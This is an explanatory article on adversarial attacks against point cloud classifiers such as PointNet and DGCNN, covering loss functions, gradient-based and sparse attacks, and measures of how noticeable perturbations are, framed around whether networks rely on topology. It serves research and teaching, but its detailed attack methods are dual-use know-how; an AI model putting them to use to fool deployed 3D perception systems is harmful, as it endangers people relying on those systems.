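# Adversarial attacks on point cloud classifiers and whether the networks rely on topological structure

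## Point clouds, their classifiers and what an adversarial example is

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space, usually on the surface of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce such sets directly. Neural networks can classify the object from the coordinates alone, and the best are right about 94% of the time on clean test shapes. But someone who knows how a network works inside can easily make it mislabel a shape by shifting the points a little, leaving the shape looking much the same.

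*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an airplane from ModelNet40, a standard collection of test shapes. After the attack shifts the airplane's points slightly, PointNet, a pioneering network for classifying raw points, labels the airplane a piano.

PointNet's classification of the airplane as a piano has at least two explanations. Nampoothiry and colleagues designed their attack to change the airplane's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, and they hypothesize that point cloud networks "implicitly rely on topological cues". But the attack also changed the airplane's geometry, meaning the position and spacing of its points and the curvature of its surface, and PointNet may have responded only to that. Opening or closing a loop in a point cloud requires moving, adding or deleting points, which also changes the geometry,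 so it takes some care to separate the two explanations.

### Where the points come from

Each point is three numbers, its x, y and z coordinates. A cloud of n points is a list of n such triples. The order does not matter, so a classifier has to give the same label for every ordering.

Most clouds in this research come from computer-aided design (CAD) models, whose surfaces are meshes of flat faces, rather than from scans. Later work copied the procedure in *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016), which drew 1,024 points at random from the mesh, with larger faces getting proportionally more, and scaled the result to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. The scaling removes absolute size, so a toy car and a real one give the same cloud. It also fixes the unit for displacements, so a shift of 0.02 is one per cent of the sphere's diameter. During training, Qi and colleagues turned each object by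 a random angle about its vertical axis and jittered every point with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.02. PointNet is therefore trained on many small random shifts, but an attacker chooses shifts deliberately.

ModelNet40, one of three datasets that are used often, has 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, such as airplane and flower pot, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Every surface is complete and free of noise, but the dataset has some faults. *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification* (Meyer and Reitmann, 2026) lists the known ones: duplicate models, files that contain several objects, and wrong labels.

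ShapeNet Part has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories. Its original purpose was marking the parts of objects (50 kinds of part in total), but attack papers also use it for classification. The categories are very uneven in size, with tables, chairs and airplanes making up 69% of the shapes and mugs numbering only 184.

ScanObjectNN contains scans of 2,902 real objects in 15 categories, taken from 700 indoor scenes. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* because they suspected that high scores on ModelNet40 meant little for real objects. Parts of the surface are missing where something blocked the scanner, and the scans often include bits of neighbouring furniture. For the hardest variant, PB-T50-RS, they cut out each object five times, using a box that they had shifted by up to half its size, rotated and rescaled.

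On the 11 categories that ModelNet40 shares with the dataset of real scans, PointNet trained on ModelNet40 classified only 42.3% of the cleanest scans correctly. Training on real scans helped a lot, but PointNet still reached only 68.2% on the hardest variant. Scans also complicate any argument about topology, because a gap that the scanner leaves in a surface becomes a hole in the cloud that the object does not have. The cloud's topology can therefore differ from the object's even without an attack.

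### How PointNet arrives at a label

PointNet passes each point separately through the same small neural network, h, which takes the point's three coordinates and outputs 1,024 numbers, called features. The result for a whole cloud is a table with one row per point and one column per feature.

PointNet then takes the largest value in each column and discards the rest:

uⱼ = max( hⱼ(x₁), hⱼ(x₂), …, hⱼ(xₙ) ), for j = 1, …, 1,024

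This step is called max pooling. It solves the ordering problem because a maximum doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The whole shape is now represented by a single list of 1,024 numbers. A second small network turns that list into one score, called a logit, for each class (40 classes for ModelNet40). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the label.

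The full version adds two side networks that each predict a matrix, one to bring the cloud into a standard alignment and a later one to do the same for the features. They raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 87.1% to 89.2%. The maximum matters more. When Qi and colleagues replaced it with an average in the simpler version, accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 83.8%.

Apart from the alignment, PointNet processes each point separately until it takes the maximum. Qi and colleagues plotted where individual features take high values and found regions of various shapes scattered through space, so the list u roughly records which regions the object reaches. No step checks whether two points belong to the same piece of surface. PointNet therefore seems unlikely to rely on topology, although a large enough version can in theory approximate any continuous function of the cloud.

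Attackers exploit the fact that, with max pooling, a point affects the output only if it has the largest value of some feature. In a toy example with two features and four points, the feature values are (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6). The maxima are 0.9, from the first point, and 0.7, from the second. Deleting the other two points changes neither the maxima nor anything computed from them, including the label. Moving the third point so that its first feature rises from 0.5 to 0.8 also has no effect, because the maximum changes only when that feature exceeds 0.9.

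The first two points are the critical points of this cloud, meaning the points that supply the maximum of at least one feature. Qi and colleagues proved that the critical points determine the output of such a network, and that there are at most as many critical points as features. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points, this limit would allow every point to be critical, but in practice one point often supplies the maximum for many features. To run PointNet on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, Meyer and Reitmann used a layer that keeps only critical points. It cut clouds of 1,024 points to between 40 and 60 distinct points, and accuracy was still 88.36%.

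Adding a point to the cloud has no effect as long as none of the point's features exceeds the current maximum for that feature. Qi and colleagues call the set of all such positions the upper-bound shape. Every cloud that contains the critical points and stays within the upper-bound shape gives exactly the same output, which explains why PointNet is so robust to accidental damage. Deleting half of the points at random reduced its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

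Deliberate damage is another matter. As *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) notes, points outside the critical set have a gradient of zero, which means that a tiny movement of such a point does not change the output at all. An attacker who follows gradients therefore learns at once which few points are worth moving. (The alignment networks blur this slightly. Each is a small PointNet with a maximum of its own, so the points that supply that maximum count too.)

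A "critical" point does not necessarily matter much to the classification. The definition stops at the pooling step, and *InfoCons* (2025) objects that it overlooks the later layers. A point may supply the maximum of a feature that barely affects the final scores. On a flat tabletop, many points have nearly the same feature values, and which of them has the largest seems to be close to an accident of sampling. Qi and colleagues also describe the critical points as the skeleton of a shape. A good skeleton keeps the shape's loops, but they based the description on looking at pictures and did not count loops.

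### Networks that use neighbouring points

Later networks let points interact. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. For each neighbour, it computes features from the point's position and the offset to that neighbour, then keeps the maximum of each feature over the 20 neighbours as the point's new features. It does this four times. After each round it finds the nearest neighbours again, using the new features instead of the original positions, so points on two different legs of a table can become neighbours. With only the point itself as neighbour, DGCNN reduces to PointNet. Transformer models replace the maximum over neighbours with a weighted sum, whose weights the network computes from the points' features (self-attention). *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues,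 2020) does this among the 16 nearest neighbours and adds the relative position of each. *PCT* (2020) applies self-attention across all the points in the cloud.

Using each point's neighbours improved accuracy, though later gains on ModelNet40 have been small. DGCNN reached 92.9% on that dataset and Point Transformer 93.7%. Six years after Point Transformer, *MS-Point* (2026) reports 94.3%, which is about 15 more test objects classified correctly, and the dataset has known labelling errors. Accuracy on real scans has improved much more, and *PointCSP* (2026) reports 92.8% on ScanObjectNN. Attack research has kept to the older networks. Nampoothiry and colleagues tested only PointNet and DGCNN, so their results may not carry over to newer designs.

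### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a classifier labels it wrongly, while a human viewer still sees the same object. Attack papers usually measure the distance between the original and changed point clouds instead of asking human viewers. Liu and Hu (2024) argue in *Explicitly Perceiving and Preserving the Local Geometric Structures for 3D Point Cloud* that the common distance measures capture shape poorly and allow visible noise.

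An attacker can add, delete or move points. Moving points has received the most attention, according to *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026). Many attacks that move points have a perturbation budget, ε, which is the farthest they may move any one point.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the changed cloud any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "piano". Let F(P) be the label the network gives cloud P, y the true class, t the chosen one and P′ the changed cloud. An untargeted attack then needs F(P′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack needs F(P′) = t. With 40 classes, any of 39 labels counts as success in an untargeted attack, but only one does in a targeted attack. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018),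 the first extensive study of such attacks, reported only targeted ones because untargeted ones were easier.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) uses the standard terms white-box, black-box and grey-box. A white-box attacker knows the network's entire design and parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit clouds and see the network's answers. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. An attacker without access to the network can still try a transfer attack, which means computing the changed cloud on a different network and hoping it also works on the target.

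The attack on the airplane moved points, and it was white-box because it used PointNet's own gradients. It was also untargeted, since the objective rewarded any label other than "airplane" rather than "piano" in particular.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the attacker's chosen class. PointNet mislabels about one ModelNet40 test object in nine with no attack at all, so the reported rate depends on whether a paper excludes those objects. A rate also means little without the budget and type of attack. Nampoothiry and colleagues compiled success rates for eleven attacks on ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part, and none is below 95%. When all the rates are this high, it is hard to tell the attacks apart by success rate, and harder still to tell which property of the shape a network depends on.

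### Geometry and topology

Bending a soft clay mug, stretching it or squashing it half flat changes its geometry, which covers properties such as position, orientation, size, curvature and the spacing of points. The mug's topology stays the same, because there is still one loop through the handle. Cutting through the handle of an undamaged mug with a wire leaves the shape almost exactly as it was but changes the topology, because it removes the loop.

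Besides loops, topology covers connected components and enclosed cavities. Snapping the handle off completely turns one component into two. A hollow rubber ball has a cavity, and even a pinprick opens it to the outside.

Topology is only loosely related to class labels. A plain table with four legs has no loops. Adding a crossbar between two of the legs creates a loop, but the object is still a table. A brick, a dinner plate and a baseball bat are topologically the same, since each is one piece with no loops or cavities. A network that relied on topology alone could not tell them apart, so it makes more sense to ask whether topology contributes anything beyond geometry.

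Strictly speaking, a cloud of 1,024 points has 1,024 separate components and no loops. Loops appear only when one joins nearby points, and which loops appear depends on the distance threshold for joining them. Persistent homology, the usual tool here, avoids choosing a single threshold. It records the scales at which components, loops and cavities appear and disappear as the threshold grows. The result is a persistence diagram, which can change when a handle breaks, but also when the points around an intact handle move slightly further apart.

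Many attack papers use "topology" for something other than its mathematical sense of components, loops and cavities. Liu and Hu say that their attack captures "local topology characteristics", but they compute filters on a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. Meyer and Reitmann call the links in such a graph topological relationships. When Wang and colleagues write that point clouds lack topological information, they too seem to mean information about which points are neighbours. This information is mostly geometric. Squeezing some points together on a flat tabletop changes the list of nearest neighbours but not the number of holes in the table. Whether an attack preserves the neighbour links therefore does not determine whether it preserves loops. Nampoothiry and colleagues use "topology" in the mathematical sense.

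### Three claims about the piano

Even with the word settled, "the attack shows that PointNet relies on topology" can rest on three quite different claims.

One claim is that the attack changes the cloud's topology, which can be tested by comparing persistence diagrams from before and after the attack. The airplane's diagram did change. But shifting a single point usually alters a few of the scales recorded in the diagram, so nearly every attack that moves points would pass this test, even if it was designed without regard to topology. The test compares only the two clouds, so it doesn't show what the network responded to.

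The claim that the topological change causes the error is much stronger, and it does concern whether the network relies on topology. Testing it requires a comparison in which the airplane's points move just as far, with just as much effort to lower PointNet's score for "airplane", but the loops and cavities stay as they were. If PointNet still labels most of these airplanes correctly, topology probably contributed to the "piano" label. If it mislabels them as often as the airplanes whose topology changed, the topological change was a by-product.

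The other claim about reliance is that a network's output follows topology when geometry varies. This can be tested without an attack. One could bend, stretch and turn a few hundred mugs, cut through the handles of half of them, and see whether the logits depend on the cut or on the other changes. A network might respond to handles in ordinary mugs and still label the airplane "piano" for purely geometric reasons, because an attacker uses whatever changes the label soonest.

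## How an attack searches for a misclassified shape

An attack that moves points is a search over 3,072 numbers, the three coordinates of each of 1,024 points. The attacker is looking for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. Xiang and colleagues write the problem as

minimise D(P, P′) such that F(P′) = t

where D is some measure of the distance between the original cloud P and the changed cloud P′, and t is the label that the attacker chose.

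This is hard to solve directly because the label gives no sign of progress. As a point slides through space, the label stays "airplane" and then suddenly jumps to "piano". The logits behind the label do change gradually, though. Working on images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition on the label with a function f of the logits, and Xiang and colleagues adopted this for point clouds:

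minimise f(P′) + λ D(P, P′)

Here f is positive until the network gives the cloud a label that serves the attacker's purpose, and zero once it does. The weight λ sets how heavily distance counts. Both terms have a gradient with respect to the coordinates, so the attacker can minimise the sum by gradient descent. Training a network works the same way, but adjusts the network's parameters instead of the points.

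### The margin loss and the weight on distance

The usual choice for f is the margin loss, which is a gap between logits:

f(P′) = max( 0, highest logit of any other class − logit of t )

Suppose PointNet gives an airplane a logit of 7 for "airplane", 4.5 for "piano" and less for everything else. An attacker aiming for "piano" starts with a margin loss of 2.5, the difference between the two logits, and the loss reaches zero when they are equal. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found the margin loss the most effective. One reason to use logits rather than probabilities is that the softmax function flattens out when one class's probability is close to 1. If "airplane" has a probability of 99.99%, a useful shift of a point barely changes that probability, but it still changes the logits.

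A loss of zero only means a tie, and a tiny further change could restore the right label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, therefore include a confidence constant κ in their untargeted version:

f(P′) = max( 0, logit of y − highest other logit + κ )

This reaches zero only when a wrong class leads by κ. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, describes κ as a minimum degree of robustness for the wrong label. Xiang and colleagues used a formula equivalent to setting κ = 0. A larger κ generally requires more movement.

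The right λ differs from shape to shape. If it is too large, the points stay where they are and the attack fails, and if it is too small, they move so far that the damage is obvious. Xiang and colleagues tried ten values per attack by binary search and kept the successful attack that changed the cloud least. This is slow. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) tried ten values of λ between 10 and 80 with up to 500 steps each, or as many as 5,000 gradient computations for one shape.

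Xiang and colleagues took 25 test shapes from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to make PointNet classify each shape as each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The L2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of all squared displacements) averaged 0.30. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that is a shift of about 0.0095 per point, or half a per cent of the diameter of the unit sphere that each shape is scaled to fit. The random jitter that Qi and colleagues added when they trained PointNet has an L2 norm of about 1.1. The attack moves the points less than this jitter does, so it works because of the direction of the shifts.

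### A worked example with three points

A small example uses a flat cloud of three points, (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). A simple classifier computes two features by max pooling, the largest x and the largest y, and uses them as the logits of classes A and B. The logits are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, so the classifier predicts A with a margin of 0.1.

To lower the margin, the attacker computes its slope with respect to each coordinate and moves the points the opposite way:

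| Point | Slope in x | Slope in y | Move | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | +1 | 0 | −0.06 in x | (0.84, 0.1) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | −1 | +0.06 in y | (0.2, 0.86) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | none | (0.5, 0.5) |

B now wins by 0.86 to 0.84. The third point is not critical, so it stays put.

The example also shows what λ and κ do. Let the first two points each move by d, and let D be the sum of squared displacements, 2d². While A is ahead, the attacker minimises 0.1 − 2d + 2λd², which is lowest at d = 1/(2λ). With λ = 20, the points stop at d = 0.025, where A still scores higher, 0.875 to 0.825. With λ = 5, they stop at d = 0.05, where the classes tie and the margin loss is zero. If κ is also set to 0.02, they move to d = 0.06, which gives the moves in the table.

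### Steps within a fixed budget

Instead of penalising distance, the attacker can fix a budget ε in advance and do as much damage as possible within it. The simplest method of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. It takes a single step:

P′ = P + ε · sign(∇L)

L is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class, so a higher L means the network is less confident in that class. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every coordinate with a nonzero slope moves by exactly ε. On the three-point cloud, FGSM with ε = 0.06 makes the same moves as in the table.

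A single step can fail when moving one point makes another the maximum. If the toy cloud has a fourth point at (0.88, 0.3), that point's gradient is zero at first because 0.9 is the largest x. One step of 0.06 moves the first point to x = 0.84, but the fourth point now supplies the maximum, so A wins by 0.88 to 0.86. If the attacker computes the gradient again, it is no longer zero for the fourth point. Moving that point to x = 0.82 gives B the win by 0.86 to 0.84, and no point has moved more than 0.06.

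Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times and enforces the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers:

P⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( P⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L) )

α is the step size, and the projection Π puts any coordinate that has gone past the limit back on it. Sun and colleagues used budgets from 0.01 to 0.075 on point clouds, with 200 steps of ε/10 each. Strictly, a limit on each coordinate lets a point travel up to √3 ε, about 1.7 times the budget, along a diagonal. To limit the point's own displacement to ε, the projection has to pull it back towards its original position until it is ε away.

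Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, compared one-step and ten-step attacks on ModelNet40 shapes that the network had classified correctly. One step made PointNet misclassify 58.8% of them, and ten steps 90.1%. For PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that groups nearby points, the rates were 36.5% and 96.4%. These figures are for a variant that drops the sign function and scales the gradient of the whole cloud to a fixed length, so points with large gradients move much further than the rest and can become visible outliers. Scaling each point's gradient separately avoids the outliers and did nearly as well with ten steps (88.1% on PointNet).

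PGD often starts from a random position within the budget, because a search that starts from the original cloud may end at a poor local optimum. The attacker can restart several times and keep the most damaging result. In an evaluation on images, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps and three restarts. Mądry and colleagues restarted from 100,000 random positions for each of five images and found very similar final losses, so a few restarts may be enough there. With max pooling, a random start also changes which points are critical, and therefore which points the gradient can move. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) uses an attack that adds points, and it handles zero gradients more directly by moving those points in random directions. The attack also starts with large steps and then shrinks them.

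The attacker must also decide when to stop. Stopping at the first wrong label keeps the change small but leaves the cloud just past the boundary between two classes. Running every step uses more of the budget and usually gives a more confident error. With the margin loss, the search stops by itself once the wrong class leads by κ, because the gradient is then zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attackers check whether the search has had enough steps by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises.

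A penalty and a budget restrict movement quite differently. An L2 change of 0.3 could mean that every point moves by 0.009 or that a single point moves by 0.3, and a penalty on the L2 norm treats the two alike. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, blame such "implicit" constraints for noticeable outliers. A budget rules out the single large move, but it gives the search no reason to stay well inside the limit. (Attackers can combine either method with other distance measures or with rules that keep points on the surface.)

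The results of the two methods are also hard to compare. A penalty attack usually succeeds eventually, so the informative measure is the distance it needed, whereas for a budgeted attack the informative measure is the success rate at a given ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls these criteria incompatible and favours plotting accuracy against the full range of budgets.

### Weighted steps and random groups of points

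Chen and colleagues start from a budgeted attack in which every point moves the same distance at each step. This is wasteful because a point with a tiny gradient moves as far as one that strongly affects the label. Their first method, WAAttack, multiplies each point's step by a weight equal to the length of that point's gradient divided by the largest single gradient coordinate in the cloud.

WAAttack also adjusts the step size to the shape. If a trial step lowers the margin loss by more than 4% of its starting value, the step size stays the same. If the loss drops by less than that, the attack multiplies the step size by 1.6, and if the loss does not drop at all, it multiplies the step size by 0.8. In tests on four networks, adaptive steps raised the success rate and shortened the attack.

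The second method, SubAttack, also chooses which points to move. It randomly divides the cloud into four groups of 256 points, which can be combined in 15 ways. At each iteration, it tries a weighted step on every combination and scores the result as the drop in loss minus a penalty for distortion. It then moves only the points in the best-scoring combination.

Chen and colleagues ran both methods for at most 50 steps with a budget of 0.16. On ModelNet40 they compared them with eight earlier attacks, including those of Xiang and colleagues (3D-Adv) and Huang and colleagues (SI-Adv). All four attacks below succeeded on at least 99.7% of shapes:

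| Attack | PointNet: L2 change | PointNet: seconds per shape | DGCNN: L2 change | DGCNN: seconds per shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 0.768 | 93.6 | 1.388 | 74.7 |
| SI-Adv | 0.561 | 0.99 | 1.096 | 0.75 |
| WAAttack | 0.181 | 0.26 | 0.332 | 0.18 |
| SubAttack | 0.163 | 0.98 | 0.296 | 0.98 |

SubAttack's change on PointNet works out to about 0.005 per point, a thirtieth of the budget, so the budget hardly constrained it. SubAttack also succeeded on at least 99.5% of shapes against CurveNet and the attention-based network PCT, and on the real scans in ScanObjectNN.

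SubAttack's improvement over 3D-Adv is probably exaggerated. Xiang and colleagues reported an average change of 0.30 for 3D-Adv, their own attack, on the harder targeted task, while Chen and colleagues got 0.77 for it on the untargeted task. The clouds, networks and scaling differ, but this suggests that Chen and colleagues did not run 3D-Adv at its best settings. They also give different figures for SubAttack with four groups on DGCNN in two tables (0.296 and 0.267). Still, SubAttack is clearly fast and needs to move the points only a little.

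### Moving only a few points

In the toy example, an attacker who can move only the first point has to shift it by more than 0.1 instead of 0.05. Sparse attacks leave most of the cloud unchanged but shift the remaining points further. Naderi and Bajić describe an early one, the "minimal attack", which adds a penalty to the PGD loss based on the number of points changed.

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, argue that such attacks ignore how points interact. Two shifts that achieve little separately may achieve a lot together. Their method, SCP, looks for points that cooperate in this way:

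1. It computes the gradient of the loss for every point and keeps the 256 points with the longest gradients as candidates.
2. It builds up a set from these candidates by checking the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope for one point changes as another moves. A candidate joins if the loss still curves upwards in every direction when the points in the set move together. In symbols, the smallest eigenvalue of C − BᵀA⁻¹B must exceed −10⁻⁶, where A is the block of the Hessian for the points already chosen, C the block for the candidate and B the block for their interaction.
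3. It moves the chosen points with the penalty method of Xiang and colleagues.

SCP succeeded on every shape in both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN against all four networks tested. On ModelNet40, it moved an average of 34 points for PointNet, 62 for DGCNN, 52 for Point Transformer and 49 for the newer Mamba3D. The minimal attack moved about as many points on PointNet (36) but succeeded only 89.4% of the time. On Point Transformer, the minimal attack moved 207 points and succeeded 54.7% of the time.

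The theory is less convincing than the results. Tang and colleagues call shifts cooperative if the loss from a weighted mix of them exceeds the weighted average of their separate losses, and they derive this from the upward curvature. Upward curvature implies that the mix has a lower loss than the average. The attacker wants a lower loss, so this may only be a sign error. But even the corrected inequality compares the mix with an average, so it doesn't support their claim that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. A better test would run the same optimiser on the same number of points, chosen by gradient length alone. Their ablations instead vary the number of points and the way of computing the Hessian.

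SCP still fooled PointNet on 87.8% of ModelNet40 shapes when it moved only two of the 1,024 points, and on 98.0% when it moved five. Each of the two points had to move roughly 0.3, about a sixth of the sphere's diameter. Removing two points from a handle traced by dozens would rarely break its loop. However, a stray point in the middle of a hole can change the scale at which the hole closes, and Tang and colleagues did not measure topology. Their result makes it unlikely that PointNet's errors require a broken handle, but it doesn't rule out every topological explanation.

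### What a success rate near 100% establishes

Each successful attack proves that a misclassified cloud exists within the measured distance of the original. A 100% success rate means that the search found such a cloud for every shape it tried. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on distortion should always reach 100%, because it can turn the input into a real member of another class. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better search might have found a misclassified cloud.

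The rate does not show which property of the shape the network was using. In the toy example, the classifier responds only to the largest x and the largest y, so it cannot be using topology, but the attack still changes the cloud's topology along with its label. If points less than 0.55 apart are joined, the original three-point cloud has two components, because (0.9, 0.1) is 0.57 from its nearest neighbour. The attack reduces that distance to 0.52, so the cloud then has one component.

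A classifier that counts components could be just as easy to fool as one that doesn't, because an attack could join or separate the components. Attacks on both might succeed 100% of the time, so the success rate doesn't show whether a classifier relies on topology. The success rate that Nampoothiry and colleagues report has the same limitation, even though they add a topological term to the search. Looking at which points moved isn't enough to settle the question either. According to *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, white-box perturbations are often closely tied to the gradients of the network the attacker used, so another network may be sensitive to different changes in the same airplane.

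## How attacks keep the perturbed shape looking the same

An attack only counts if the changed cloud still looks like the original object. Attackers can't have a person judge this during gradient descent, so they use formulas to estimate how noticeable a change is. Each formula gives a low score to some changes that a person would notice at once.

### Distances between two clouds

The point-wise L2 norm compares each point with its own original position:

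L2 = √( Σᵢ ‖p′ᵢ − pᵢ‖² )

The L2 norm can be the same for many small shifts as for one large shift, so it can't be relied on to detect outliers. It can also be large when the cloud hasn't changed, for example when two points at opposite corners of a table swap places. The cloud is still the same because its points are unordered.

The Chamfer distance avoids that problem by comparing each point with the nearest point of the other cloud. Let d(p, Q) be the distance from a point p to the nearest point of a cloud Q. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, use the version with squares in both directions:

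Chamfer = (1/n) Σ d(p′, P)² + (1/n) Σ d(p, P′)²

The first sum runs over the changed cloud P′ and the second over the original P. Both terms are averages over a whole cloud, so a few stray points barely raise them.

The Hausdorff distance replaces the average with a maximum:

Hausdorff = max d(p′, P), over all points p′ of P′

This catches a single outlier, but it gives the same value whether one point or 500 points are that far out, and it doesn't measure roughness below the maximum. The full definition also takes the maximum in the other direction and keeps the larger of the two. Attack papers often leave out the second direction, and the measure then misses areas that have lost their points. If every point on a wingtip moves onto another part of the airplane, the one-way distance can be zero even though the wingtip is gone.

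Both distances also depend on how densely the points cover the surface. A point that slides to the middle of a gap between its neighbours is still on the object, but it is some distance from every original point. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, therefore measure the Hausdorff distance to a surface of triangles fitted through the original cloud, so sliding along that surface adds no distance. With a limit of 0.05 from the surface, their attack succeeded on 89.8% of shapes against PointNet but only 34.5% against DGCNN. An attack with just an L2 budget succeeded more often (99.1% and 42.0%), but it had twice the budget and five times as many steps, so it is unclear how much the surface limit lowered the success rate.

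### An example with 1,024 points

Suppose a square tabletop is a grid of 32 × 32 points, spaced 0.04 apart. Raising every point by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of √(1,024 × 0.01²) = 0.32 and leaves the tabletop slightly higher but otherwise unchanged. Raising a single point by 0.32 gives the same norm, but that point now floats above the table at a height eight times the spacing between neighboring points.

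A third change moves the points up and down by 0.01 in a checkerboard pattern. This roughens the whole surface, and its L2 norm is also 0.32.

| Measure | Raise all points by 0.01 | Checkerboard, up and down by 0.01 | Raise one point by 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average displacement | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum displacement | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Chamfer distance (squared, both ways) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
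| Hausdorff distance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Curvature disagreement (defined below) | 0 | about 0.03 | about 0.001 |

The Chamfer distance is half as large for the floating point as for the lifted table, even though nobody could see the lift. The Hausdorff distance detects the floating point, but it cannot distinguish the smooth tabletop from the rough one. None of the first five measures can, because they don't account for whether neighbouring points move together.

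### Measures of curvature and spacing

Wen and colleagues estimate the curvature at a point p from its k = 16 nearest neighbours q:

κ(p) = (1/k) Σ | ⟨ (q − p)/‖q − p‖, n ⟩ |

Here n is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at p. κ is 0 on a flat tabletop, where every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, and approaches 1 on a sharp spike. The curvature disagreement is the average of (κ′(p′) − κ(p))², where p is the original point closest to p′. In the example, it is about 30 times higher for the checkerboard than for the floating point, whereas the Hausdorff distance is higher for the floating point. Because the curvature disagreement is an average, it too is poor at detecting single outliers.

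The uniformity measure concerns spacing. Wen and colleagues took it from PU-GAN, a network that makes sparse clouds denser:

Uniformity = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (mᵢ − m̄)² / m̄ ] × [ (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ − d̄ᵢ)² / d̄ᵢ ]

mᵢ is the number of points in a small ball around point i, and m̄ is the number that an even spread would put there. dᵢⱼ is the distance from the j-th point in the ball to its nearest neighbour, and d̄ᵢ is what that distance would be in an even arrangement. A high value means clumps and gaps. The two brackets multiply, though, so a ball with exactly the expected number of points scores zero even if they sit in tight pairs. The formula also leaves out the original cloud altogether. An evenly sampled piano scores as well as an evenly sampled airplane.

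Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, measure how much the curvature varies from place to place. For each point they take the standard deviation of κ over its nearest neighbours, written C(p). This is high where a table leg meets the top and low in the middle of the top. The curvature standard deviation distance (CSD) compares it before and after the attack:

CSD = √( Σᵢ (C(p′ᵢ) − C(pᵢ))² )

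CSD does not detect changes that alter the curvature evenly. On the checkerboard tabletop, every point away from the rim has the same κ of about 0.17, so the standard deviation of κ there is still zero and only the rim contributes to CSD. A flat panel that bows into a smooth, even curve would also score low. Because κ depends only on angles, CSD stays at zero if the whole object doubles in size.

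### Matching the curvature: GeoA3

GeoA3, the attack by Wen and colleagues, adds three of these measures together and uses the sum as the penalty on distance:

Chamfer + 0.1 × Hausdorff (squared) + 1.0 × curvature disagreement

GeoA3 otherwise uses the penalty method from the previous section, with 500 steps and ten rounds of binary search for the penalty weight. It replaces the margin loss with the cross-entropy for the target class, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in that class, even after the label has changed.

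Like Xiang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues ran 2,250 targeted attacks on ModelNet40 shapes, and every attack on PointNet succeeded. They scored the perturbed shapes with a different measure, geometric regularity, which reflects the worst spike in the cloud. For each point, they averaged the distances from its neighbours to the tangent plane (the flat plane that best fits the surface there), then took the largest average. Their attack, GeoA3, scored 0.097, against 0.177 for the attack by Xiang and colleagues.

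By this measure, the Hausdorff term mattered most, although the paper focuses mostly on the curvature term. Removing the Hausdorff term raised the score to 0.159, while removing the curvature term raised it only to 0.106 and removing the Chamfer term to 0.102. This doesn't show that the curvature term is useless, because a measure of the worst spike favours a penalty on the worst outlier. The more aggressive loss also worsened regularity, which improved to 0.082 with the margin loss.

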